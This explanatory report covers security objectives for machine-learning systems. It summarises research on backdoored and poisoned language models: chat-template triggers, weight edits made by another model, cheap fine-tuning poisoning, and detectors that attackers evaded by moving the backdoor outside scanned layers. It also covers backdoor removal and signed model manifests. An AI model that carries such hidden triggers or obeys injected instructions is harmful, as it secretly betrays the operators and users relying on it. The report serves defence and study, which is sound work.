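# Security objectives for machine-learning systems: model lineage, runtime behaviour and the limits of accuracy

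## What are the security objectives of a machine-learning system?

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from training data and partly from code that programmers write. Its core is a model, which contains numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs its task well enough. A security objective for such a system is a property that must hold even when someone is trying to break the system. Accuracy, the usual measure of a model, is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. It does not show where the files came from, whether someone altered them after the test, or what the system will do under attack.

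Computer security has long had three objectives, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out for federal agencies in 2004 in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. Confidentiality fails when information reaches people who have no right to it, integrity when someone improperly changes or destroys it, and availability when its users cannot access it. NIST's glossary still limits the term *security objective* to these three. A separate NIST entry, for security in general, includes a broader definition, "protection against intentional subversion or forced failure", which adds accountability.

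Confidentiality, integrity and availability are security objectives for machine-learning systems too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Machine learning principles*, advises designers to work out how an attack on any of the three in a model would affect the wider system. An earlier version, NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), reported that compromises of all three had already occurred. But these categories are broad. "Integrity" covers a corrupted weight file, a poisoned training set and a server that runs last month's configuration, and an engineer would look for each of those in a different place. Five narrower objectives separate such cases: artifact integrity, lineage, deployment reproducibility, controlled runtime behaviour and security observability. Keeping weights and training data secret is a further objective, with its own attacks and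 defences, and is outside the scope of this report.

### From training data to a running service

Suppose a software team wants a coding assistant that runs on its own machines. The developers download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. They choose a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so it can run on cheaper hardware. They then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the company's own code and save the result as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that loads alongside the downloaded ones. They deploy the assistant with access to a source-code repository and a shell, a command line through which it can run other programs. If the assistant misbehaves, it can edit the company's code and run commands on the company's machines.

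Several people have probably handled the downloaded file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe a similar case in which a developer downloads a quantized coding assistant. They point out that the original developers of large models typically publish full-precision weights, and that community members make the quantized files people deploy. Most of those files are in the GGUF format. In April 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing open-weight models, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Downloaders often take a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

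A model goes through several stages before it reaches users, and an attacker can interfere at any of them. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an open-source industry body, divides the process into nine stages, from planning to monitoring, and gives an example attack for each.

The process starts with data, and NCSC stresses that whoever collects, cleans and labels it directly influences the model's behaviour. But an attacker may not need to alter the data. In one OpenSSF example, the attacker edits the configuration file that sets how much data comes from each source, changing an even split to 70/30 in favour of the less reliable source. Every record is unchanged and still passes its checks.

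Training usually begins from existing weights, so an insider who swaps those weights just before a scheduled retraining run affects every later stage. During evaluation, someone who tampers with the test set can make a bad model pass. A model that passes goes into a registry, the organisation's store of approved versions, where an attacker with access can replace the model package after testing. Deployment combines the model with a container image, a bundle of software and settings from which a server starts the program. A compromised image can leak data or corrupt outputs even if the model is untouched. An insider can still substitute another version at the serving stage, when the model answers real requests.

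The application code stays the same in nearly all of these cases, so reviewing it would find nothing. Datasets and models change often for good reasons, and NCSC warns that this makes malicious changes difficult to tell from legitimate updates. It recommends that owners record every change to an asset throughout its life.

### The files that shape behaviour

An artifact is any file that shapes a deployed model's behaviour. The weights are the obvious one, but a model release contains several others.

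| Artifact | What it does | What a change to it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers learned in training | Alter any output |
| Configuration | Specifies the model's structure, such as its number of layers | Stop the model from loading, or build a different structure |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units that the model processes | Make a dangerous string look different to the model |
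| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the text that the model reads | Insert instructions that the user never wrote |
| Adapter | Adds extra weights to a base model | Change behaviour while the base weights stay identical |
| Loading code | Reads the other files and assembles the model | Run an attacker's commands on the machine that loads it |

*Transformers*, the widely used Hugging Face library, reads the configuration file to reconstruct the model's architecture before it loads the weights or the tokenizer, as *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains. A missing or inconsistent configuration often makes a model unusable, even if its weights are good. The tokenizer, adapter and loading-code rows list risks described in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which also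 observes that model artifacts are large, opaque and hard to inspect. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) distinguishes inert data files in a model repository from executable ones, and adds that a file may be safe to inspect but unsafe to serve.

Very small edits to a model's weights can change its output. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) analysed the models that ship with Apple's operating systems. On a test iPhone or iPad running iOS 26.1, changing 16 bytes in one weight file flipped the model's output on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. A 64-byte edit to another model, which predicts whether a user will engage with a widget, flipped the result on every input tested. The weight files in the study average a little over one megabyte, so these byte counts are a poor guide to how large an edit a language model of many gigabytes would need. They do show that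 file size and general appearance are useless for detecting such edits.

The chat template is the easiest artifact to overlook. A language model processes its input as one sequence of text units and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers, so a template has to mark which words come from the user, the assistant and the operator. In GGUF files, the template is a small program stored with the weights that runs on every request. Fogel and colleagues changed only this program, adding fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. The added lines inserted hidden instructions whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. The coding-assistant team could compare every weight in such a file with the original and find no difference.

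### Digests, manifests and signatures

Three tools from ordinary software security help with such changes. The first is a digest, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the file is a page of text or forty gigabytes of weights. Any change to the file produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. Comparing digests would reveal the 16-byte edit to the Apple model without anyone running the model or guessing which inputs to try.

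A digest covers a single file, and a release usually contains many, so a manifest lists every file in the release with its digest. The team can also use it to notice a missing file, an extra one, or a tokenizer left over from an earlier version.

An attacker who can replace the files may also be able to replace the manifest, so the publisher signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the owner of the secret key signed exactly this content. Because the manifest contains the digest of every file on the list, one signature protects them all.

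A valid signature does not prove that a model is free of tampering. OpenSSF cautions that signing only helps if the recipient verifies the signature and checks that it comes from an appropriate source, because an attacker can sign a doctored model with their own key and the signature will still verify. Guidance on AI supply chains from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which the US National Security Agency and NCSC co-sealed, adds that digests and signatures verify a file against its source but do not reveal changes made before publication.

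### The five objectives

Artifact integrity means that every file the system loads is identical to the one that the organisation approved. It fails when someone replaces a package in the registry between testing and release. It also fails if the coding assistant loads the approved weights with an edited chat template, because the objective applies to the whole set of artifacts.

Lineage is the chain of datasets, parent models and processing steps from which a model was made. As a security objective, it requires the organisation to know that chain and have evidence for it. NCSC cites a demonstration in which researchers made a language model produce false output and uploaded it to a public hub, disguised as a clean copy of a popular model. Anyone who downloaded it would have received an intact copy of the wrong model. Lineage also matters after an incident. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues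 (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide for security reviews, ask whether a team that finds a problem in its data could trace it to the point where it entered the dataset. The coding-assistant team could do that for its own fine-tuning data, but for the data behind the downloaded model it depends on what the original developer and the person who quantized the weights chose to record.

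Deployment reproducibility is the ability to rebuild a deployed system from its records and get the same behaviour within a stated tolerance. It lets the team check that the system in production is the one it tested. It fails, for example, if the team tests the assistant with one chat template and serves it with another. This can affect security. Fogel and colleagues describe earlier research, ChatBug, which found that a mismatch between the training and deployment formats can lead a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

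The definition allows a tolerance because exact repetition is often impossible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends reproducible builds, in which users assemble a model from published components and compare the result with a checksum. OpenSSF, however, considers it unlikely that running a training pipeline twice will produce the same model. It also expects that a model will often give somewhat different answers to the same request, and that tests will therefore often have to accept an approximate match. The two positions are compatible if teams require an exact match for copying and packaging, where software can produce one, and set a tolerance for training and for the model's answers.

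Controlled runtime behaviour means that what the deployed system does, including its outputs, tool calls and network connections, stays within limits the operator has set. This objective can fail even when every file is intact and every parent model is known. In prompt injection, for example, the assistant opens a file in the repository that contains text addressed to it, such as an instruction to run a command, and may follow it. NCSC suggests limiting the model's access to sensitive data and placing rule-based controls outside the model.

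Security observability is the ability to detect and reconstruct an attack from what the system records. Marshall and colleagues ask how you would know that outputs were wrong if they caused no reported errors. NCSC adds that the operator cannot rely on the model to identify a spike in its own error rate. The objective can fail because records are missing. If the team's logs record that the assistant ran a destructive command but omit the model version and the text that preceded the command, nobody can tell whether a tampered template or a prompt injection caused it. The objective can also fail when there are plenty of records, as in OpenSSF's example of an attacker who sends harmless but statistically unusual inputs, which set off repeated alarms until the staff stop paying attention.

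### Averages and adversaries

Accuracy is an average over the inputs that the tester expects. If $D$ stands for the distribution of test inputs $x$ with their correct answers $y$, and $f$ for the model, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)=y\,].$$

Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the attacker, who may be able to send inputs, alter files, or both. A security objective is met only if the required property holds under every action in $A$. A single exception violates the objective, however rare that exception would be in normal use.

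A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs by chance in one request out of a million, a test set of 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 99% chance of not containing it. Even if the model fails on every triggered request, its average accuracy over ordinary traffic falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points, although the attacker who planted the phrase can use it at any time.

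Testing more inputs helps only up to a point. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, a report on the NCSC's 2022 principles, relays the warning that it can be almost impossible to verify a model on every input it might meet, since there could be billions. Filters for bad inputs are limited too. OpenSSF notes that for many attacks on machine learning there are "merely probabilistic defenses", which struggle against an adversary who can try many times. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The chance may be higher in practice because real attackers learn from their failures.

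Some controls avoid the problem because they do not depend on which input the attacker picks. A digest comparison catches any change to a file, including changes that nobody thought to test for. A limit outside the model can also hold for every input. If the coding assistant's machine has no route to the internet, the assistant cannot send the company's code there, whatever text the model produces.

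## Why can an accurate model still be compromised?

A model can score well on every test and still contain a working backdoor, because the score and the backdoor concern different inputs. Accuracy ($\text{Acc}$) depends only on how the model $f$ answers inputs $x$ from the test distribution $D$. For a backdoor, let $\tau(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and let $\hat{y}$ be the output the attacker wants. The attack success rate is

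$$\text{ASR}(f)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,f(\tau(x))=\hat{y}\,].$$

If many outputs would suit the attacker, such as any program with a certain security hole, each of them counts as a success.

Suppose that a share $q$ of ordinary inputs contains the trigger by chance. Then

$$\text{Acc}=(1-q)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}+q\,\text{Acc}_{\text{triggered}},$$

so even a model that gets every triggered input wrong loses at most $q$ of its accuracy. A tester could measure the attack success rate separately, but would need to know the trigger. Researchers can report the rate because they planted the backdoors themselves.

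The one-in-a-million trigger from the previous section has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 prompts. If it appears once and the model answers wrongly, the score falls by 0.01 percentage points. For a model with 90% accuracy, the score already varies by about 0.3 points (one standard error) between random tests of this size. A test would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and the tester would still have to notice one odd answer among some 300,000 ordinary mistakes.

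### Edited models that kept their scores

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) measured both rates on three small open-weight models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. They gave another language model a written description of a backdoor and had it edit the weights directly, without any training. The edited models classified reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to turn positive verdicts into negative ones when a single symbol appeared at a fixed place in the prompt.

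The team made three edited versions of each model for each of two review collections (films and businesses), for a total of 18 runs. After each run, it closed the editing session and loaded only the saved weights, using the original tokenizer, prompt format and code, so any new behaviour had to come from the weights. It then tested each version on about 4,000 fresh reviews from each collection and on general benchmarks.

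| Measurement | Mean over 18 runs |
|---|---|
| Attack success, same review collection | 99.21% |
| Attack success, the other review collection | 97.55% |
| Change in accuracy on clean reviews | +0.29 points |
| Change on seven multiple-choice benchmarks | +0.07 points |
| Change in instruction following | −0.44 points |
| Change on school mathematics problems | −0.91 points |

Before the edits, the symbol caused at most 5.1% of positive reviews to be classified as negative, so the edits account for nearly all of the attack's success. On average, the edited models also did slightly better on clean reviews.

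These averages combine gains and losses. On clean reviews from the collection not used for editing, the accuracy of one model's edited versions fell by only 0.09 points, yet about 46 of their roughly 4,000 answers changed. They misjudged more positive reviews and fewer negative ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting errors for each class separately and testing strings that resemble a suspected trigger, since some edited models reacted to those too. When the researchers edited models using business reviews and tested them on film reviews, errors on the similar strings rose by 8.75 to 10.5 points.

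In one run, an edit changed 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights without changing its scores on clean reviews or mathematics. Comparing the file's digest with the publisher's would have exposed the edit immediately. The average run cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes.

The experiment covers one simple task, one prompt format and one kind of trigger. Reversing a verdict on a review is much easier than making a large coding model write a plausible security hole, so the 99% figure may not carry over to that case.

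### Poisoned training examples

Other experiments put backdoors into coding models by training them on malicious examples. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a demonstration by the security company AISLE. Mada used an adapter to backdoor each of five open-weight models with different architectures. The models inserted malicious code into specific codebases and behaved normally elsewhere. The trigger is the project the model is working on, so a benchmark of small, self-contained programming problems would never contain it.

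Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, ran a similar experiment in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, which relied on a report in The Register, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when a user told it not to. It could, so she then tried to add a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour.

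Digital Trends gives no attack success rate, benchmark scores or number of test prompts, so the experiment is better evidence that poisoning is cheap than that it leaves accuracy unchanged. Paxton-Fear said that trusting open-weight models that people fine-tune and share online would probably take more than performance tests and promises of secure code, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg (*Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*).

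She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that size made no difference when the poison entered during a model's original training. The researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. A few hundred documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made the poison a much smaller share of their data. The two experiments need not conflict, because they concern different stages of training, and in neither did a larger model offer protection.

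### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that whoever builds certain simple neural networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to every weight. An auditor who has the weights can also run the model on any test, so the result applies to accuracy tests too.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) summarises the proof's assumptions and the later work. The proof applies to two types of two-layer network, both built using random numbers. For each type, it assumes that a particular mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. For one type, the problem is to tell data with a faint, hidden repeating pattern from pure noise (continuous learning with errors). For the other, it is to detect, in noisy data, a hidden direction that involves only a few of many variables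 (sparse principal component analysis). A fast way to detect the backdoor would also be a fast way to solve the corresponding problem, so if the problem has no fast solution, there is no fast way to detect the backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues later extended this kind of result to pretrained image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that, for a class of deeper networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor from the weights.

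All three results assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Kaneko considers an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, and reaches the opposite conclusion. The backdoor works only if the model learns from these examples how to recognise the trigger. The attack therefore fails if the rule for recognising the trigger is too hard to learn, and an auditor with access to the weights can reconstruct any rule that the model can learn.

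None of these proofs establishes or rules out undetectable backdoors in the language models people download. Kaneko's argument gives defenders some hope against poisoning of the kind Paxton-Fear carried out, but it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as in the Tsinghua experiment. Those edits were probably far from cryptographically undetectable, since some of the models reacted to strings similar to the trigger.

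### Searching a suspect model

A practical search for a backdoor can start by running the suspect model and looking for side effects. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models. When the input contains a trigger, the model's attention (how strongly it connects each part of the text to the others) follows an unusual pattern, and the range of likely outputs changes. Microsoft also found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be prompted to repeat parts of them, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner therefore has far fewer candidate triggers to test.

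Results for this approach vary widely. Khilar reports that the best published method that runs the suspect model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. In an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, methods that used optimisation to search for the trigger recovered only about 16% of what they sought, roughly the same as guessing random sentences.

Khilar's own method reads the trigger from the weights and never runs the suspect model. It begins with the difference $\Delta W$ between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted version. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a certain token (a word or part of a word), the difference should affect that token unusually strongly. For each token $k$, the method computes

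$$\sigma(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert\Delta W_i\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the base model's internal representation of token $k$ at a given layer, and $\Delta W_1,\dots,\Delta W_m$ are the changes to the matrices that take it as input. The raw score $\sigma(k)$ is of little use by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to raise the scores of the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, these scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts the token's average score across clean fine-tunes, $\mu(k)$, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores, $s(k)$. It takes each token's highest normalized score across the scanned layers and returns the token with the highest one, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

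Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main test. The method identified a token from the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which covered two small architectures and six trigger phrases. In a separate test it flagged none of six clean models, although a simpler version had flagged two. These samples are small. With no false alarms in six models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

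Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar placed the backdoor in layers outside the scan and disguised the scanned layers, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. Khilar also trained two models, each at four settings, to keep the trigger's score low, and the method failed on all eight resulting models. Their backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each model, so a better way of combining the layers might recover it.

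The method needs the original base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. A team with a downloaded coding assistant could make those fine-tunes itself, since they need not be for the same task. But Khilar worked with full-precision weights, and quantization rounds most of a model's weights, so the team would need to check whether the trigger's trace survives rounding. It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Khilar did not test models much above a billion weights, and cites a different weight-based detector whose performance fell as models grew. That detector scored a backdoored model higher than a clean one 100% of the time at 1.5 billion weights and 65% of the time at 7 billion, compared with 50% for random guessing.

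A scanner that works without a reference copy would be more practical for most downloaders. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested one that looks for candidate triggers, examines the model's internal activity and inspects its outputs. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

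The scanner's usefulness depends on which labels lead a team to reject a model. If the team rejects only models labelled "backdoored", it catches four of the five backdoored models and rejects no clean ones. If it also rejects those labelled "suspicious", it catches all five but rejects every clean model too. Tanveer presents the scanner as a tool for deciding which models to investigate, and does not claim that it can clear a model for use. The same 22 models were used during the scanner's development, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

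Even a low false-alarm rate matters when a public hub scans many files. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 999, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. Tanveer's 17 clean models are far too few to show a false-alarm rate as low as 1%.

The backdoors in these tests may also differ from those a capable attacker would make. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post describing tests on a few hundred backdoored models, argues that existing experiments rely on cheap fine-tunes that nobody is likely to put into production. It also criticises the usual assumption that a backdoor links one specific phrase to one specific behaviour. If these criticisms are right, published detection rates probably overstate how often a careful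 attack would be detected.

### Removing a backdoor

A team that finds a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents a repair method called NEEDLE. The defender must know the trigger to use it, but doesn't need a clean copy of the model or the poisoned training data.

The method first compares the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger. The average difference gives a direction $b$ that represents the backdoor. Kim and colleagues found that $b$ overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, editing the weights so that they could no longer write anything along $b$ raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

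NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. It computes the part of $b$ that lies outside them, $u=(I-RR^\top)b$, and changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

After this edit, $b^\top W'=0$ and $R^\top W'=R^\top W$, so the matrix's output has no component in the backdoor direction and is unchanged in the refusal directions. The method edits the middle and later layers in order, correcting for the effects of earlier edits. In the same test, the full method raised harmful responses by 5.8 points.

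Kim and colleagues tested six attacks on each of two models with about four billion weights. Average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.67% on Google's Gemma and from 99.08% to 5% on Alibaba's Qwen, with average capability losses below 1%. The backdoors that inserted a secret key into generated code stopped working completely. Those that made the model refuse ordinary requests were harder to remove because the unwanted behaviour was itself a refusal, and one still succeeded 15.5% of the time on Qwen.

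Other repair methods were less reliable. Further fine-tuning on clean examples left average attack success at 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. Adding the known trigger to those examples lowered it to about 29% on both. A method called CROW, which penalises abrupt changes between layers, lowered attack success to 5% on Gemma but reduced the model's capability by almost 15%. On Qwen, attack success was still 63% after CROW. Several of these methods work without knowledge of the trigger, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

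NEEDLE requires the defender to know the trigger, which limits its use on a downloaded model. A detector such as Khilar's may supply only one token of a longer phrase, and the defender must work out the rest. The repair would also leave in place any second backdoor with an unrelated trigger that nobody has found. If a trusted publisher has a clean copy, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. A repaired model is a new file, so it needs its own digest and a full set of tests.

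### What accuracy tests can catch

Accuracy tests expose some attacks. The small edits to Apple's models in the previous section flipped the output on nearly every input the researchers tried, so an ordinary test would have revealed them immediately. Even a selective backdoor can do damage beyond its target. In one of the 18 Tsinghua runs, the model's score on 512 school mathematics problems fell by 6.25 percentage points, equivalent to 32 problems. A team that repeats the same test for every release would notice a drop of that size.

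Testing also restricts the attacker's choice of trigger. Khilar cites a proof that a backdoor must reduce accuracy on clean data, and that the reduction is larger when inputs like the trigger occur naturally more often. An ordinary test is therefore more likely to catch an attacker who picks a common word than one who picks a rare phrase.

Comparing next-word probabilities can be more sensitive than comparing accuracy scores, because the probabilities may shift before any answer changes. Tanveer measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. A backdoor in the small model GPT-2 produced a divergence of 0.926, far above Tanveer's limit of 0.01 for a stealthy edit. But a backdoor in the larger Phi-2 altered only about 0.0002% of the weights. On the eight prompts tested, it produced a divergence of 0.000015 and never changed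 the model's most likely next word.

A large shift can also be harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text produced a divergence of 0.862 from the original, almost as much as the backdoor did. After a sudden change, the team should therefore check what else changed in the release, including training data, quantization and settings. If the score has dropped but the weights still match the approved digest, the cause may be another file, such as an altered chat template.

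## Are the loaded files the ones that were approved?

To check artifact integrity, a team needs to compare the files with a record of the approved ones each time the model loads. The record must be one that attackers cannot change undetected, such as a signed manifest.

In June 2025 OpenSSF released OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard format for signed manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors from companies such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends OMS in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which also explains when to sign and when to verify.

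### Creating the signed manifest

The signing program first computes a digest for each file. If file $i$ has path $p_i$ and contents $F_i$, and $H$ is the hash function, the manifest is

$$M=\{(p_1,H(F_1)),\,\dots,\,(p_n,H(F_n))\}.$$

For the coding assistant in the earlier example, the list would include the GGUF file that holds the weights and chat template, the company's adapter, and any separate configuration or loading code. CoSAI advises against signing each file separately because users would have to fetch and check many signatures. Someone could also combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still verify.

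The program then writes the manifest in a canonical form, $C(M)$, which has a fixed order and layout. Otherwise two programs could write the same list as different bytes, and a signature on one version would fail on the other. The program can also compute a root digest for the whole release, a short string that other records can use to refer to the release.

Finally, the program signs the canonical manifest with a secret key $s$:

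$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_s(C(M)).$$

OMS stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model files are unchanged and the same method works for any model format.

CoSAI recommends signing model files as soon as training produces them. If an insider alters the model between training and publication, a signature made only at publication will cover the altered version. A second signature at publication is still useful because it records what the organisation chose to release. Fine-tuning or quantizing the model later creates new files that the original signature does not cover, so whoever does this has to sign those too.

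### Keys, identities and the log

OMS works with ordinary secret keys, certificates from a company's own certificate authority, and Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Long-lived keys are a risk because an attacker who steals one can sign malicious files with it. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training job uses a login token to prove its identity to a certificate authority. The authority issues a certificate that links the signature to that identity and lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a running list of signing events that others can inspect. The publisher distributes proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

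The log makes it visible when a rogue insider releases a model under the company's name, but it doesn't prevent the release, although Sigstore presents it as a way to do so. An insider who controls the training job could still obtain a valid signature, and the company would find out only if someone compared the log with its planned releases.

### What a signature can claim

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. Each names the identity that makes it.

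| Claim | What the signer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has this digest | The publisher lists the digest of every file in the release |
| Provenance | This process made the model from these inputs | The company states which base model and data it used for its adapter |
| Property | The model has this property | An evaluator states the model's score on a benchmark |

Users can check an integrity claim by recomputing the digests. They can rarely check a provenance claim themselves, because that would mean repeating the training, so they rely more on the signer's honesty. They can check a benchmark score by rerunning the test if they have the same test set.

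A valid signature proves who made a claim, but not that the claim is true or that the model is safe. A publisher could sign a backdoored model and its accuracy score, and every signed claim would be true. CoSAI's remedy for false claims is to reduce trust in the signer afterwards, which does not help users who have already run the model.

The publisher's signature does not show that a particular organisation approved the model. For example, an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. A team should therefore keep its own signed list of approved releases and check the root digest against it, in addition to checking the publisher's signature on first download.

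### Checking before loading

Verification follows the signing procedure in reverse:

1. Check that the signer is one the organisation trusts for this model.
2. Verify the signature on the manifest.
3. Recompute the digest of every file and compare it with the manifest.
4. Stop if a digest differs, a file is missing or an unlisted file is present.
5. Apply any other rules, such as a ban on certain file formats.

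If $v$ is the public key, $P$ the set of paths in the manifest, $P'$ the set of paths on disk and $F'_i$ the contents now found at path $p_i$, the files pass only if

$$\mathrm{Verify}_v(C(M),\sigma)=\text{valid},\qquad P'=P,\qquad H(F'_i)=H(F_i)\ \text{for every } i.$$

The first step guards against attackers who sign files with their own keys. For Sigstore signatures, the user gives the OMS command-line tool the signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it.

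CoSAI recommends verifying files immediately after download and again just before loading them into memory. The second check catches changes made in storage, including changes by insiders. *Sentry*, a paper on a faster way to hash models (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. A model hub can verify signatures too, but CoSAI says users should still do so themselves. If they do, a compromised hub cannot alter a signed model without detection.

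Some publishers already sign their models, including NVIDIA, which has attached an OMS signature to every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But according to Fogel and colleagues, the GGUF files on Hugging Face circulate without signatures or records of how they were made. The coding-assistant team would have to create and sign its own manifest, which would reveal changes made after the download but not before it.

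### The cost of hashing a large model

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. A program that hashes 2 GB per second needs 70 seconds to check it. The signature adds almost no time, because it covers only the short manifest. Gan and Ghodsi signed a 558-byte record on a graphics processor (GPU) in about nine milliseconds.

The choice of hash function greatly affects how long hashing takes. Gan and Ghodsi took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion weights, on an ordinary processor, or about 0.33 GB per second. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take seven minutes. SHA-256 is faster on recent Intel and AMD processors because they have special instructions for it.

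Standard hashing is slow partly because it works through the data in order. Each step combines the next block of data, $B_i$, with the result of the previous step, $h_{i-1}$:

$$h_i=c(h_{i-1},B_i).$$

Conventional hashing processes a file in sequence, so no step can begin until the one before it has finished. Sentry instead uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each block separately, combines the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains. Because the blocks are hashed separately, a GPU can process thousands of them at once. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, and about 20 rounds of pairing reduce them to a single digest.

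A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi compared three ways of reading them.

| Method | How it works | Extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all the layers into one continuous block, then hashes it | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | Computes a digest for each layer, then combines them | 54 MB |
| In-place | Hashes all the layers together without moving them | 54 MB |

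The in-place method was the fastest in most tests. It ran 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a hash function for which the CPU had no special instructions. With SHA-256, it ran up to about 30 times as fast on the main test GPU and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The per-layer method was usually slower, but its separate digests can show which layers changed after fine-tuning.

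A 30-fold gain would cut the check for the 140 GB model to a little over two seconds, but the gain may not hold at that size, since the largest model in the study was GPT2-XL. The 140 GB model would also have to be split across at least three GPUs like the main one used in the tests, which had 48 GB of memory.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, claim that a GPU can cut the time needed to check a 100 GB model from several minutes to seconds. Their own estimates suggest a smaller saving. They expect an ordinary processor to hash 10,000 models averaging 50 GB in 50 to 100 hours. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, so a 100 GB model would take 36 to 72 seconds. Sentry's timed runs are firmer evidence, although they cover much smaller models.

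GPU hashing has two practical limitations. A Merkle tree produces a different digest from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the signer and the verifier must use the same tree and block size. Sentry also hashes only the weights in GPU memory, so the chat template, tokenizer and loading code still need an ordinary file check. For a server that restarts once a week, 70 seconds of ordinary hashing is a short delay. GPU hashing is more useful for a service that starts new copies of a large model throughout the day.

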